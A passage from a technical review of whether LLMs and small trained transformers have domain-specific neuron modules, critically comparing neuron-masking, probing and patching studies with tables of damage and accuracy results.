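As with inserted task vectors, even a successful swap doesn't show whether the signal adjusts one shared mechanism or switches on separate modules.

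## Switching off neurons: whether decodable domains have parts of their own

If a domain has its own module, switching off that module should hurt performance on that domain but not on the others. Most researchers look for modules among the feed-forward neurons. They score how selectively each neuron responds to each domain, set the top neurons for one domain to zero while the model runs (masking), and measure how much performance drops on every domain. Repeating this for each domain fills a damage matrix, with one row per masked set and one column per tested domain. Separate modules produce large values on the diagonal and values near zero everywhere else.

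Armstrong and colleagues score neurons by domain share. If $M_{d,n}$ is the average absolute activation of neuron $n$ on text from domain $d$, its share for that domain is

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

The two neurons in this made-up example have the same total activity but very different shares.

| Neuron | English | Code | Spanish | Chinese | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
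| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 / 2.0 = 30% |
| B | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 / 2.0 = 70% |

With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each. Armstrong and colleagues count a share above 60% as a strong preference, which means the neuron is more than 4.5 times as active in one domain as it is on average in the other three.

Losing neurons hurts any network, so they subtract the effect of masking equally many random neurons. With $L_d$ for the loss on domain $d$, the damage from masking the neurons of domain $d'$ is

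$$\Delta_{d' \to d} = L_d(\text{mask } d') - L_d(\text{random mask})$$

The loss is the cross-entropy of the next-token predictions, measured in nats. A rise of one nat means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

### Subjects and languages in three models

Armstrong and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. They used two sets of four domains. One set divided exam questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other was English, program code, Spanish and Chinese. For each domain, they masked the 2% of neurons with the highest share, after excluding the 0.1% that were most active overall.

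| | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None | 0.65–1.14% |
| Average damage to the matching domain | 0.121–0.181 in accuracy | 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to other domains | 0.031–0.076 in accuracy | −0.012, −0.060 and 0.006 nats |
| Largest overlap between two masked sets | 1.6% | 0.3% |

In Mistral-7B, the average diagonal damage was 3.37 nats, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 29. Masking the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, which corresponds to a fall in probability by a factor of over 5,000, but raised the loss on English text by only 0.013 nats. Half a percent of the model's neurons (2,293) accounted for 6.09 of the 8.58 nats.

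For subjects, a logistic regression probe identified the domain with over 85% accuracy, but no neuron passed the 60% threshold. Some neurons still responded more to one subject than to the others. The 99th percentile of the largest share was as high as 38.8%, and a neuron with that share is almost twice as active in one subject as in the others on average.

Masking a subject's neurons also damages that subject more than the others, although the paper describes the damage as flat. If the accuracy values are fractions, masking a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points more than masking random neurons did, and on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points more. The paper also states that the average drop for the masked subject (the diagonal) is never more than 2.4 times the average drop for the others (the off-diagonal). But in the model with an off-diagonal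 average of 0.031, the diagonal average is at least 0.121, which is at least 3.9 times as large. Subjects therefore show weak selectivity, far below that of languages.

Elementary science complicates the comparison because its questions all come from ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, while those for the other three subjects come from MMLU. Masking the elementary science neurons hurt performance on every subject. The difference in source also makes the probe's task easier, since a probe could recognise elementary science by its dataset. Elementary science also supplies 450 of the roughly 1,050 questions, so a classifier that always guessed it would be right 43% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues report no word-count baseline and no depth profile for this probe.

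They also present the small overlap between masked sets as a sign of separate modules, but the scoring method makes a small overlap almost inevitable. A neuron's shares across domains add up to 100%, so it can hardly rank near the top for two of them. Two random sets, each containing 2% of the neurons, would overlap by about 1%. Most pairs of subject sets overlapped by less than that, even though masking them hurt performance on several subjects.

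Most of the masked neurons didn't have a strong preference. The four nearly separate sets of 2% make up about 8% of all neurons, and at most 1.14% of all neurons passed the threshold, so at least six in seven masked neurons fell below it. The paper is inconsistent about how concentrated the damage is, giving the average damage from masking 2% of the neurons as 94% of the maximum in one place and 72% in another.

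### Code neurons and arithmetic

Switching off a module for code shouldn't affect accuracy on word problems in English. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on 150 questions from the maths benchmark GSM8K. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to random masking, in percentage points.

| Masked neurons | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
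| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

With 150 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about five points. The losses from masking code neurons are much larger than that in all three models, but most of the other changes aren't.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that code neurons carry mathematical reasoning. The neurons may instead do something simpler that code and arithmetic both need, such as responding to digits, brackets or equals signs. A neuron like that would get a high share for code because the other three domains were Wikipedia articles and Spanish and Chinese sentences, and masking it would disrupt written calculations. Either way, these neurons serve more than the domain used to select them.

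### Why languages and subjects might differ

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text consist of largely different tokens, so they push different neurons in different directions during training. Biology and physics texts share most of their tokens and sentence structures, so they update mostly the same neurons. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary any training data. Testing the explanation would require training otherwise identical networks on data with different amounts of token overlap.

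One of their arguments for it counts against it. They attribute the 10-point GSM8K loss from masking Llama's Chinese neurons to Chinese mathematics in its training data. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and has presumably seen more of this material, yet it lost only 1.3 points when its Chinese neurons were masked.

The study also measures damage differently in its two halves, using loss on running text for languages and accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects. An earlier experiment on a slightly older version of Mistral-7B, reported in *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024), suggests that this difference may matter. For each kind of text, the researchers removed the neurons that were unusually active on it until next-token accuracy on that text fell by about 20%. The table shows the remaining accuracy for three sciences, as a percentage of the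 original.

| Text tested | Physics neurons removed | Chemistry neurons removed | Biology neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Chemistry | 96% | 79% | 96% |
| Biology | 98% | 100% | 78% |

The table's diagonal is low by design, but its other entries are not, and they show clear selectivity between academic subjects. The texts for all three sciences come from the same collection of datasets, so a difference in source probably doesn't explain this selectivity. Pochinkov and colleagues had no random-mask baseline, but general damage would have affected all three sciences.

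On MMLU questions, removing physics or chemistry neurons had a selective effect only in physics. Removing the physics neurons cut college physics accuracy to 73% of its original value, while removing the chemistry neurons left it unchanged. College chemistry accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases, to 78% of its original value without the physics neurons and 80% without the chemistry neurons. These scores are noisy, since removing code neurons apparently raised abstract algebra accuracy to 118% of its original value, but they suggest that two subjects can look more separate when the model predicts text than when it answers exam questions. This may be because knowing chemical vocabulary helps the model predict chemistry text, while an exam answer is a single letter.

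Token overlap also can't fully explain which neurons languages share. Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, trained a translation model on 30 languages paired with English and recorded which neurons were active for each. In the first layer of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, languages from the same family shared more neurons, including Arabic and Hebrew, which use different scripts. Maltese overlapped noticeably with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed many words.

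Tan and colleagues found that the overlap between languages grew through the encoder, which reads the source text, and shrank through the decoder. Armstrong and colleagues found that Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, while those for English and code were spread out. Many of the Spanish and Chinese neurons may therefore help to produce words in those languages. Removing the Chinese neurons would then ruin the model's predictions of Chinese text even if it used the same neurons to understand Chinese and English.

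### Language neurons that the model hardly needs

A neuron that is active mainly in one language isn't necessarily important for that language. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared two ways of choosing language neurons in Llama 2 7B. The older method, LAPE, measures how often each neuron is active in each language. The paper's own method traces the model's output back through the network to give each neuron a relevance score for every text, then picks neurons whose scores in one language are dominated by a few unusually large values.

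They masked each set and tested the model on MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and Belebele in Vietnamese. Subtracting their results for random masks of the same size gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Masked neurons | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in English | +3.3 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Active in Chinese | +2.1 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| Active in Vietnamese | +0.7 | +1.1 | +2.3 |
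| Relevant to English | −7.7 | −3.8 | −8.7 |
| Relevant to Chinese | −0.1 | +1.5 | −2.6 |
| Relevant to Vietnamese | −9.7 | −4.5 | −13.7 |

Masking the neurons chosen by activity did less harm than masking random ones in every case. Masking those chosen by relevance did more harm, but only the Vietnamese set did the most damage to its own language, and masking it also lowered the English score by almost 10 points. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive, but on these benchmarks even "selective" is too strong for the English and Chinese sets. The drops aren't fully comparable across languages, because the unmasked model scored only 34.7% on C-Eval, the Chinese benchmark, where guessing gives 25%, so its Chinese score had little room to fall.

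These results seem to contradict those of Armstrong and colleagues, who also chose neurons by activation but found huge damage. The benchmarks may again be part of the reason, since a model that can no longer write Chinese may still pick the right letter. But the same masking of LAPE's neurons in the chat version of Llama 2 barely affected written answers either, lowering the average rating of its Chinese answers only from 6.8 to 6.7 out of 10. So the choice of neurons probably matters too. LAPE counts how often a neuron is active, whereas domain share measures how strongly. The studies also used different models.

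Both methods can miss neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some neurons mark a language by taking negative values, which methods based on positive activation miss. Setting these neurons to their typical values for another language helped switch the output language. Domain share uses absolute values, so it would detect a neuron that is strongly negative in Chinese and near zero elsewhere. It would miss a neuron with a value of −1 in Chinese and +1 in the other three languages, because each language's share would be 25%.

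Even when masking has an effect, a model may have other ways to answer. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) gradually switched off the neurons for widely used languages in Llama-3.1-8B. The model fell back on other languages, but it still gave some answers in English, Spanish and French when the neurons for those languages were off.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

The best evidence for modules within a single language comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which selects neurons by their influence on the answer. The study covers 46 tasks, nearly all in English or in symbols, from four cognitive domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem has two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. If $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $m$ is the model's preference for the original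 answer over the alternative, the neuron's score is

$$a_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

A neuron scores high only if it responds to the difference between the two versions and the answer depends on its response. The score can therefore identify neurons that domain share misses, such as one that is equally active in physical and social problems but affects the answer only in the physical ones.

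For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons and, while the model solved a different task, replaced their activations with those from that task's alternative version. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

This intervention removes a neuron's contribution and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also set the neurons to zero. The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for other tasks in the same domain and for tasks in the other domains.

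| Domain of the chosen neurons | Alternative activations: same domain / others | Set to zero: same domain / others |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

When the neurons were set to zero, the selectivity remained but the losses were much smaller, so the model could do most of each domain's work without them. Larger sets of neurons were also less selective. When the researchers gave the top 5% of neurons the alternative activations, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. For social reasoning, the difference between domains wasn't statistically significant across the six models.

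Shared vocabulary explains only part of the pattern. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons reproduced the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping them by the similarity of their prompts scored at most 0.39. GPT-2, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and the other domains.

Format is harder to rule out because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and several formal tasks are versions of the same sums. The scores also come from the last token before the answer, where the format of the answer matters most. Some of the selectivity within domains may therefore reflect similar prompts and answers.

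This study and that of Armstrong and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Across the six models in this study, switching off physical reasoning neurons damaged that domain 3.9 times as much as the others, which was taken as evidence of modularity. Armstrong and colleagues found a ratio that high for academic subjects in at least one of their three models, but concluded that modules were absent. The two studies also define domains differently. The biology and law exams used by Armstrong and colleagues may call for similar reasoning about different facts, while the subject-verb agreement and addition tasks in this study need different computations.

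Two earlier studies also found neurons that matter for particular tasks, but did not show that other tasks work without them. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) estimated how much the loss would change if each neuron in Llama-2-7b were set to zero. Switching off the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on each task lowered the average score from 87.7 to 76.0 on classification and from 45.6 to 32.0 on text generation. Switching off random neurons lowered the scores to 84.8 and 42.3. These averages include only each task's score with its own neurons switched off, so they show that the neurons matter for that task but not whether other tasks need them too.

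Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, divided T5's feed-forward neurons into groups that tend to be active together. They ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted the right answers on four datasets. Adding noise to the top 10% of groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all groups, reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell sharply on five datasets that were not used in the ranking, so these groups seem to be a mechanism shared by many classification tasks rather than one module per task.

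### Task partitions in untrained networks

Some of these patterns exist before a network has learned anything. Pochinkov and colleagues repeated their selection of neurons in a Mistral model with random weights. The overlaps between the neurons selected for different kinds of text correlated with those in the trained model, though training changed many of them substantially. Random weights can produce this because similar texts contain similar tokens and so activate similar neurons. If curly brackets are common in code, some neurons in an untrained network will respond to them by chance and appear selective for code. A count of selective neurons therefore needs an untrained network as a baseline, as a probe does.

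By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found almost no such pattern in untrained networks. For each function, they selected the 1% of neurons that best predicted a label, and these sets overlapped by about 1%, as expected by chance. Their labels were subtler, such as which of two meanings a word has or whether a stated fact is true, so differences in vocabulary helped less in predicting them. The two results are compatible if untrained networks distinguish kinds of text but not meanings.

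Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, from scratch and scored its neurons at every step. They used the same scores as the study of cognitive domains and compared the top-scoring 1% of neurons (983) for each of 14 tasks. The main result concerns three grammatical tasks in which a word like "this" or "these" determines whether the next noun is singular or plural. One task uses regular nouns, one uses irregular nouns, and one puts an adjective before the noun.

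With random weights, the regular and irregular tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, while each shared less than 3% with the adjective task. During training, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks rose in two jumps, at steps 18–19 and 79–80 in one run and at steps 23–25 and 74–75 in the other. It ended above 50% in the first run. Individual neurons entered and left the shared set throughout training, and over 1,100 did so at least three times.

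Li and Li don't settle what causes the initial pattern, but the position of the words probably explains much of it. They score neurons at the last token before the noun. In the regular and irregular tasks, that token is "this" or "these", so it differs between the two versions of a problem. In the adjective task, it is the same adjective in both versions. Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward step side by side in each layer, so the first layer's neurons depend only on the current token. They therefore can't respond to the difference between the two versions of an adjective problem, and Li and Li found that their scores for that task were exactly zero. However, inserting a random word or a punctuation mark before the noun didn't remove the first-layer neurons from the regular and irregular tasks, which doesn't easily fit this explanation.

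The study shows how two very similar tasks come to share neurons, but gives less evidence about how domains separate. Apart from a brief increase, neurons for physical reasoning stayed no more specific than at the start, but the model had hardly begun to learn those tasks. Li and Li suggest that specialisation appears only in domains the model is learning. The evidence so far comes from two runs of one small model and, for the jumps, from a single grammatical construction.

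### What decodability without modules looks like

Suppose the activations from two domains form two clouds of points, with one axis for each neuron. If neuron $i$'s average differs by $\delta_i$ between the domains and its standard deviation is $s_i$, and if the neurons vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best linear probe has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{s_i}\right)^2}\right)$$

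where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sum doesn't depend on how many neurons contribute to it. Four neurons that each differ by a full standard deviation give a sum of 4 and an accuracy of 84%. So do 10,000 neurons that each differ by a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

If four neurons carry the difference between two domains, the domains' clouds of activations are shifted along just four axes, and those neurons could belong to a module. If 10,000 neurons carry it, the shift is spread across all 10,000 axes, and the clouds overlap almost completely along each one. If each of these neurons has a standard deviation of 1 and an average activation of 1.00 in biology and 1.02 in law, law's share of the two averages combined is only 50.5%. Masking any 200 of them would leave the probe's accuracy at 84%, and no set of neurons would be active for law but not for biology. The academic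 subjects that Armstrong and colleagues studied are probably closer to this case, while Chinese is closer to the case with a few strongly selective neurons.

A diagonal shift can also hide modules. For example, tasks in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues had separate directions but not separate groups of neurons. Two domains could likewise use perpendicular directions that each run through thousands of neurons. Every neuron would then serve both domains, and a damage matrix for neurons could look flat. To find such modules, each row of the matrix would have to remove a set of directions instead of a set of neurons.

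## Small networks trained from scratch on known tasks

Researchers who train small networks from scratch choose which tasks the networks learn and in what order, neither of which is known exactly for a language model. They know the rule behind every input, so the task labels are exact, and they can train identical networks on different data and compare the results. Most of these networks have one to four layers, so the findings may not carry over to large models, but they do show which internal structures are possible and what kind of training leads to them.

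### Copying the first or the last token

Bruijns and colleagues varied how often each task appeared during training. In their setup, a two-layer transformer is given four five-token strings with their answers and must infer from them whether to copy the first or last token of a fifth string. It outputs its answer at the colon after that string.

They compared two curricula, or schedules of training data. In the balanced curriculum, each rule applied to half of the sequences throughout. In the imbalanced curriculum, 90% of the sequences followed the copy-last rule at first. This share gradually fell to 50% and stayed there for the last part of training.

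All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to apply both rules to new sequences, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced curriculum did. The other 78 copied one of the two candidate tokens but chose the right one only about half the time. Their training loss kept falling, so they were memorising the 20,000 training sequences.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation. When Bruijns and colleagues drew new sequences in every epoch, leaving no fixed set to memorise, 19 of 20 imbalanced networks learned the rules but none of the 20 balanced ones did. The gradual change in the mix wasn't essential, since all five networks in each direction learned both rules with a constant 85:15 mix, though more slowly.

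### Removing the second attention block

Bruijns and colleagues tested which components each rule depends on by replacing the output of the second layer's attention block with its average. They included only networks that had learned both rules.

| Curriculum | Copy-first accuracy after removal | Copy-last accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |

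They conclude that the imbalanced networks have separate circuits for the two rules, while the balanced ones send both through the same block.

The tokens come from a set of 50, so the first and last tokens of a string are the same one time in 50, or 2%. A network that always copied the last token would therefore score 2% on copy-first and 100% on copy-last. The damaged imbalanced networks scored almost exactly that, with 2.06% on copy-first. Copying the last token may be their default, and they may need the second attention block only to override it.

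The two balanced scores add up to about 95%, so these networks apparently still produced one of the two candidate tokens in most cases, but the examples did not affect which one. The damage seems to have removed the choice between the rules but left the ability to copy.

The result for the imbalanced networks is also only half of a double dissociation, the criterion that Saha and colleagues use for modules. The other half would be a component whose removal hurts copy-last and spares copy-first, but the main ablation results cover only the attention blocks.

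### Where the rule is stored

Bruijns and colleagues used activation patching. They changed the answers in a sequence's four examples to fit the other rule, which made the network switch rules. They then restored one component's activations from the original run and measured how much of the original accuracy came back.

They restored the parts of the second attention block separately. An attention head computes a query vector $q_t$ at the current position $t$, and a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$ at every position $s$ it can attend to. Leaving out scaling, its output is

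$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts} v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} \propto \exp(q_t \cdot k_s)$$

Queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies from there. The table gives the share of accuracy recovered.

| Restored part of layer 2 | Imbalanced: copy-first | Imbalanced: copy-last | Balanced: copy-first | Balanced: copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
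| Keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Values | 19.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the feed-forward block | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the balanced networks, restoring the keys alone recovered both rules. In the imbalanced networks, copy-first depended more on the keys and copy-last more on the feed-forward block, but restoring either component could partly recover either rule. Restoring keys and values together recovered copy-last completely, although these networks can do copy-last without that attention block. The imbalanced networks therefore have two overlapping pathways, each contributing more to one rule, rather than two separate modules. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 37 points.

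### Solving both tasks with little task identity at the answer

Bruijns and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the rule at the final colon after each attention and feed-forward step. The rule was strongly decodable in the later layers of the imbalanced networks but not in those of the balanced networks, even though the balanced networks solved 99% of the sequences under either rule. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, since the probes had 1,000 sequences for 128 coordinates.

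The patching results suggest how this is possible. Only the queries at the final colon can affect the answer, and restoring the queries had no effect. Keys come from every position, so the information about the rule may be in the examples or the tokens of the fifth string, where nobody probed for it.

The rule is likely encoded at the tokens of the fifth string. In these networks the second attention block writes the answer, and it can't fetch a token from positions before the one where that token appears. The simplest account is that, after the first layer, the keys of the fifth string's first and last tokens depend on the rule in the examples, and the colon attends to the one that matches. Keys at the examples could also contribute by drawing attention away from the wrong token. The experiment can't distinguish these accounts because it restored the whole block's keys at once. Probing each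 position and patching the keys one position at a time would distinguish them.

After the second attention block, the colon holds the answer, but this needn't make the rule linearly decodable. Suppose the block adds a vector $e(a)$ for the token $a$ that it copied. All 50 tokens are equally likely to be first or last, so the average activation is the same under both rules:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{first}] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{last}] = m + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{a} e(a)$$

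Here $m$ is the average of everything else in the activation, which we assume doesn't depend on the rule. The equal-means theorem of Belrose and colleagues then implies that a linear probe can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. If the activation also held the first and last tokens, a nonlinear classifier could still work out the rule by checking which one matches the answer. If the copied vector also included the token's position, a linear probe could read the rule from the position.

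The imbalanced networks can't rely on this arrangement alone. Their last feed-forward block contributes to the answer and takes only the activation at the colon as input, so it can respond differently to the two rules only if that activation differs between them.

### Selective refusal

This difference in structure affected the refusal training described earlier, in which the networks had to refuse one rule and keep applying the other. The refused rule made up 90% of the fine-tuning sequences and the other rule 10%.

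The imbalanced networks rarely refused the wrong rule at any point in fine-tuning. The balanced networks did so mainly early on, and they later recovered their accuracy on the rule they were meant to keep. Shared pathways therefore made selective training slower and less stable, but still possible.

Patching the fine-tuned networks showed that refusal used the same components as the original task. For example, moving the keys from a refused sequence into a run on the other rule caused a refusal in the balanced networks. The activations at the colon for the two rules started out nearly perpendicular in the imbalanced networks and almost parallel in the balanced ones.

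Refusals spread less in networks with more specialised components, but this link was weaker in deeper networks. Across many training settings, the correlation between specialisation and how far refusals spread at their peak was −0.70 in two-layer networks (about half of the variance) and −0.21 in four-layer ones (4%). A few balanced networks also developed specialised components by chance, and refusals spread less in these too, so specialisation seems to matter more than the curriculum that produced it.

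In the copying task, which rule came first made little difference. Order mattered more in a second experiment, where four-layer networks learned artificial sentences with rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". During training, the share of sentences that broke a rule rose from 5% to 80% for some networks and stayed at 40% for others. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, the networks with the rising share broke fewer rules than those with the constant 40% when a prompt tested a rule directly. They also depended more on first-layer attention to the word that triggered the rule. Networks trained with a share that fell from 80% to 5% did about as badly as those trained with a constant 80%.

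### Few or many Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues varied the number of tasks. Each task is a Markov chain with 10 states that generates sequences of up to 256 steps. A two-layer transformer can predict these sequences either by identifying the chain or by using an induction head.

A network that identifies the chain can use probabilities stored in its weights. Telling 94 chains apart takes only $\log_2 94 \approx 6.6$ bits, so a short stretch of the sequence may be enough. An induction head works on any chain but has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence. Over 256 steps, each state occurs about 25 times on average, which gives only a rough estimate of the probabilities of the ten possible next states.

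The number of training chains determined which strategy the networks learned:

| Training chains | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Identifies the chain |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms an induction head first, then switches to identifying the chain |
| More than about 7,000 | Keeps the induction head |

In the middle range, a researcher could therefore find a different mechanism in the same network depending on when training stopped. The upper limit is extrapolated from the time before the switch, which Gibson and colleagues found grew roughly as $(7000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains. By this formula, a network trained on 6,300 chains takes 25 times as long to switch as one trained on 3,500. A second estimate of the limit, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, was about 5,000.

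The lower limit depends on which strategy develops first. Near 94 chains, networks trained on the same data from different starting weights could develop either strategy. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the limit. Feeding the chain's true identity into the last feed-forward block raised the limit about tenfold, so a network that receives the task as a tag is more likely to rely on the task's identity.

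### What the chain's signal contains

The signal that identifies a chain is an average of vectors for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Gibson and colleagues point out that these pair vectors must be nonlinear. If each were a sum $f(x) + g(y)$ of a part for the first symbol and a part for the second, the average over a long sequence would be

$$\sum_x p_x \,\bigl(f(x) + g(x)\bigr)$$

where $p_x$ is how often symbol $x$ occurs. This depends only on the frequencies of single symbols. The sequences ABABAB… and AABBAABB… would give the same average because both are half A and half B, although their transitions are quite different. The first feed-forward block supplies the necessary nonlinearity.

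During training, the information the average carries about the chain grew towards its maximum of $\log_2 K$ bits. Results from linear decoders suggested that the average encodes which chain is likely rather than the chain's transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues saw distinct clusters with up to 128 chains, but the activations have only 64 coordinates, so the signal can't have a separate perpendicular direction for every chain.

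Gibson and colleagues also trained a simplified network that can't form an induction head. It predicted new chains almost optimally when it was trained on very many chains and its average had at least about 100 coordinates, enough for a 10-by-10 table of probabilities. The average apparently contained the transition statistics, so a probe could identify the chain even though the network doesn't represent which chain it is.

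### Recurrence rules with and without tags

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 126. Each number depends on the previous two:

$$q_t = a_1 q_{t-1} + a_2 q_{t-2} \pmod{127}$$

The coefficients $(a_1, a_2)$ are the task. Starting from 1 and 2, the rule (1, 1) gives 3, 5, 8, and the rule (2, 3) gives 7, 20, 61.

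In the tagged version, a token before each number identifies the rule, which can change at every step. In the untagged version, one rule applies to the whole sequence and the network has to infer it. A two-layer network learned ten tagged rules but only two untagged ones. With more layers or wider activations, networks learned three untagged rules. The paper gives the limit for ordinary training as three in one place and four in another. Adding rules one at a time during training raised the limit to five with two layers and ten with four layers.

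Chen and colleagues conclude that inferring a rule is harder than following a tag, but the amount of data also differed. The tagged networks had 300,000 training sequences, while the untagged ones had about 11,300 per rule. With four untagged rules, the networks reached high accuracy on their training data but stayed near chance on new sequences, as we would expect if they had too few examples.

The rules also seem to share parts of the network. A network trained on 30% of one rule's possible sequences failed to generalise that rule, but it succeeded when it also trained on 50% of the sequences from another rule. Adding only 5% of the first rule's sequences, however, stopped the network from generalising the second rule. Both effects would make sense if the rules benefited from the same representation of numbers but also competed for it.

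### Decoding the recurrence rule by layer and position

Chen and colleagues probed only untagged networks, where a probe can't simply read the rule from a tag.

They trained networks on the rules (1, 1) and (2, 3) and fitted linear probes to the outputs of the attention heads and to the feed-forward neurons. The table gives the AUROC in each network's last layer, averaged over the third to sixteenth numbers. In the first layer of the two-layer networks, the AUROC was always between 0.47 and 0.50.

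| Layers | Coordinates per activation | Heads | Attention | Feed-forward neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2 | 0.492 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 512 | 4 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 256 | 2 | 0.502 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 512 | 2 | 0.942 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 512 | 4 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

How well the rule could be decoded from attention also depended on position. In the second layer of the narrower four-head network, AUROC was 0.789 at the third number, 0.933 at the fourth and at least 0.974 after that. The first three numbers almost always identify the rule, because the two rules give the same third number only when $q_2 = -2q_1 \pmod{127}$, which holds for 127 of the 16,129 possible starting pairs, or 0.8%. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the low score at the third number. The rule still became easier to decode as more numbers confirmed it.

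The first layer's failure can be explained, at least for attention, by how often each number appears. Over all starting pairs, every number from 0 to 126 is equally common at each position under both rules. If the attention weights don't depend on the numbers, the output is a sum of one contribution per number, so its average is the same for both rules and a linear probe can't tell them apart. Identifying the rule requires comparing at least three numbers, which takes a nonlinear step.

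In the two-layer network with 256 coordinates and two heads, a linear probe could not read the rule from the output of the second attention block, but could read it almost perfectly from the neurons immediately after it. As with the product in the earlier square example, the feed-forward block turned a nonlinear pattern into one the probe could read.

### One-layer networks that solve the task

The one-layer networks are harder to explain, since they also learned the task, though more slowly. One possibility is that they don't need to know the rule. In a proof about what transformers can compute, Chen and colleagues combine two recurrence rules into a longer one that both obey. For the rules (1, 1) and (2, 3), this gives

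$$q_t = 3q_{t-1} + 2q_{t-2} - 5q_{t-3} - 3q_{t-4} \pmod{127}$$

The formula correctly continues 1, 2, 3, 5 with 8 and 1, 2, 7, 20 with 61. A network could use the formula to predict every sequence from the fifth number on, without inferring the sequence's rule.

One of their tests rules this out, at least for the wider one-layer network. They gave the network eight numbers, the last three of which identified the rule, and varied only the fifth. The combined formula uses the fifth number to predict the ninth, so it would be right for only one of the fifth number's 127 possible values. The network was right over 95% of the time, so it must rely mainly on the last three numbers, and no single linear formula in three numbers works for both rules.

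Its computation must then differ between the rules in a way the probes didn't detect. Each probe on this network's neurons had 4,096 coordinates and only 2,000 training sequences, so it could have missed a weak signal. It's also possible that only a nonlinear probe can read the difference. Chen and colleagues leave the question open. They also didn't change the decodable signal in the two-layer networks, so we don't know whether those networks use it.

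### Penalising connections

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* tested whether a network divides its work when training penalizes its connections. Most of its experiments used a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons that received two seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computed $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at the same time. Each result had its own group of output neurons. During training, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed unnecessary connections towards zero.

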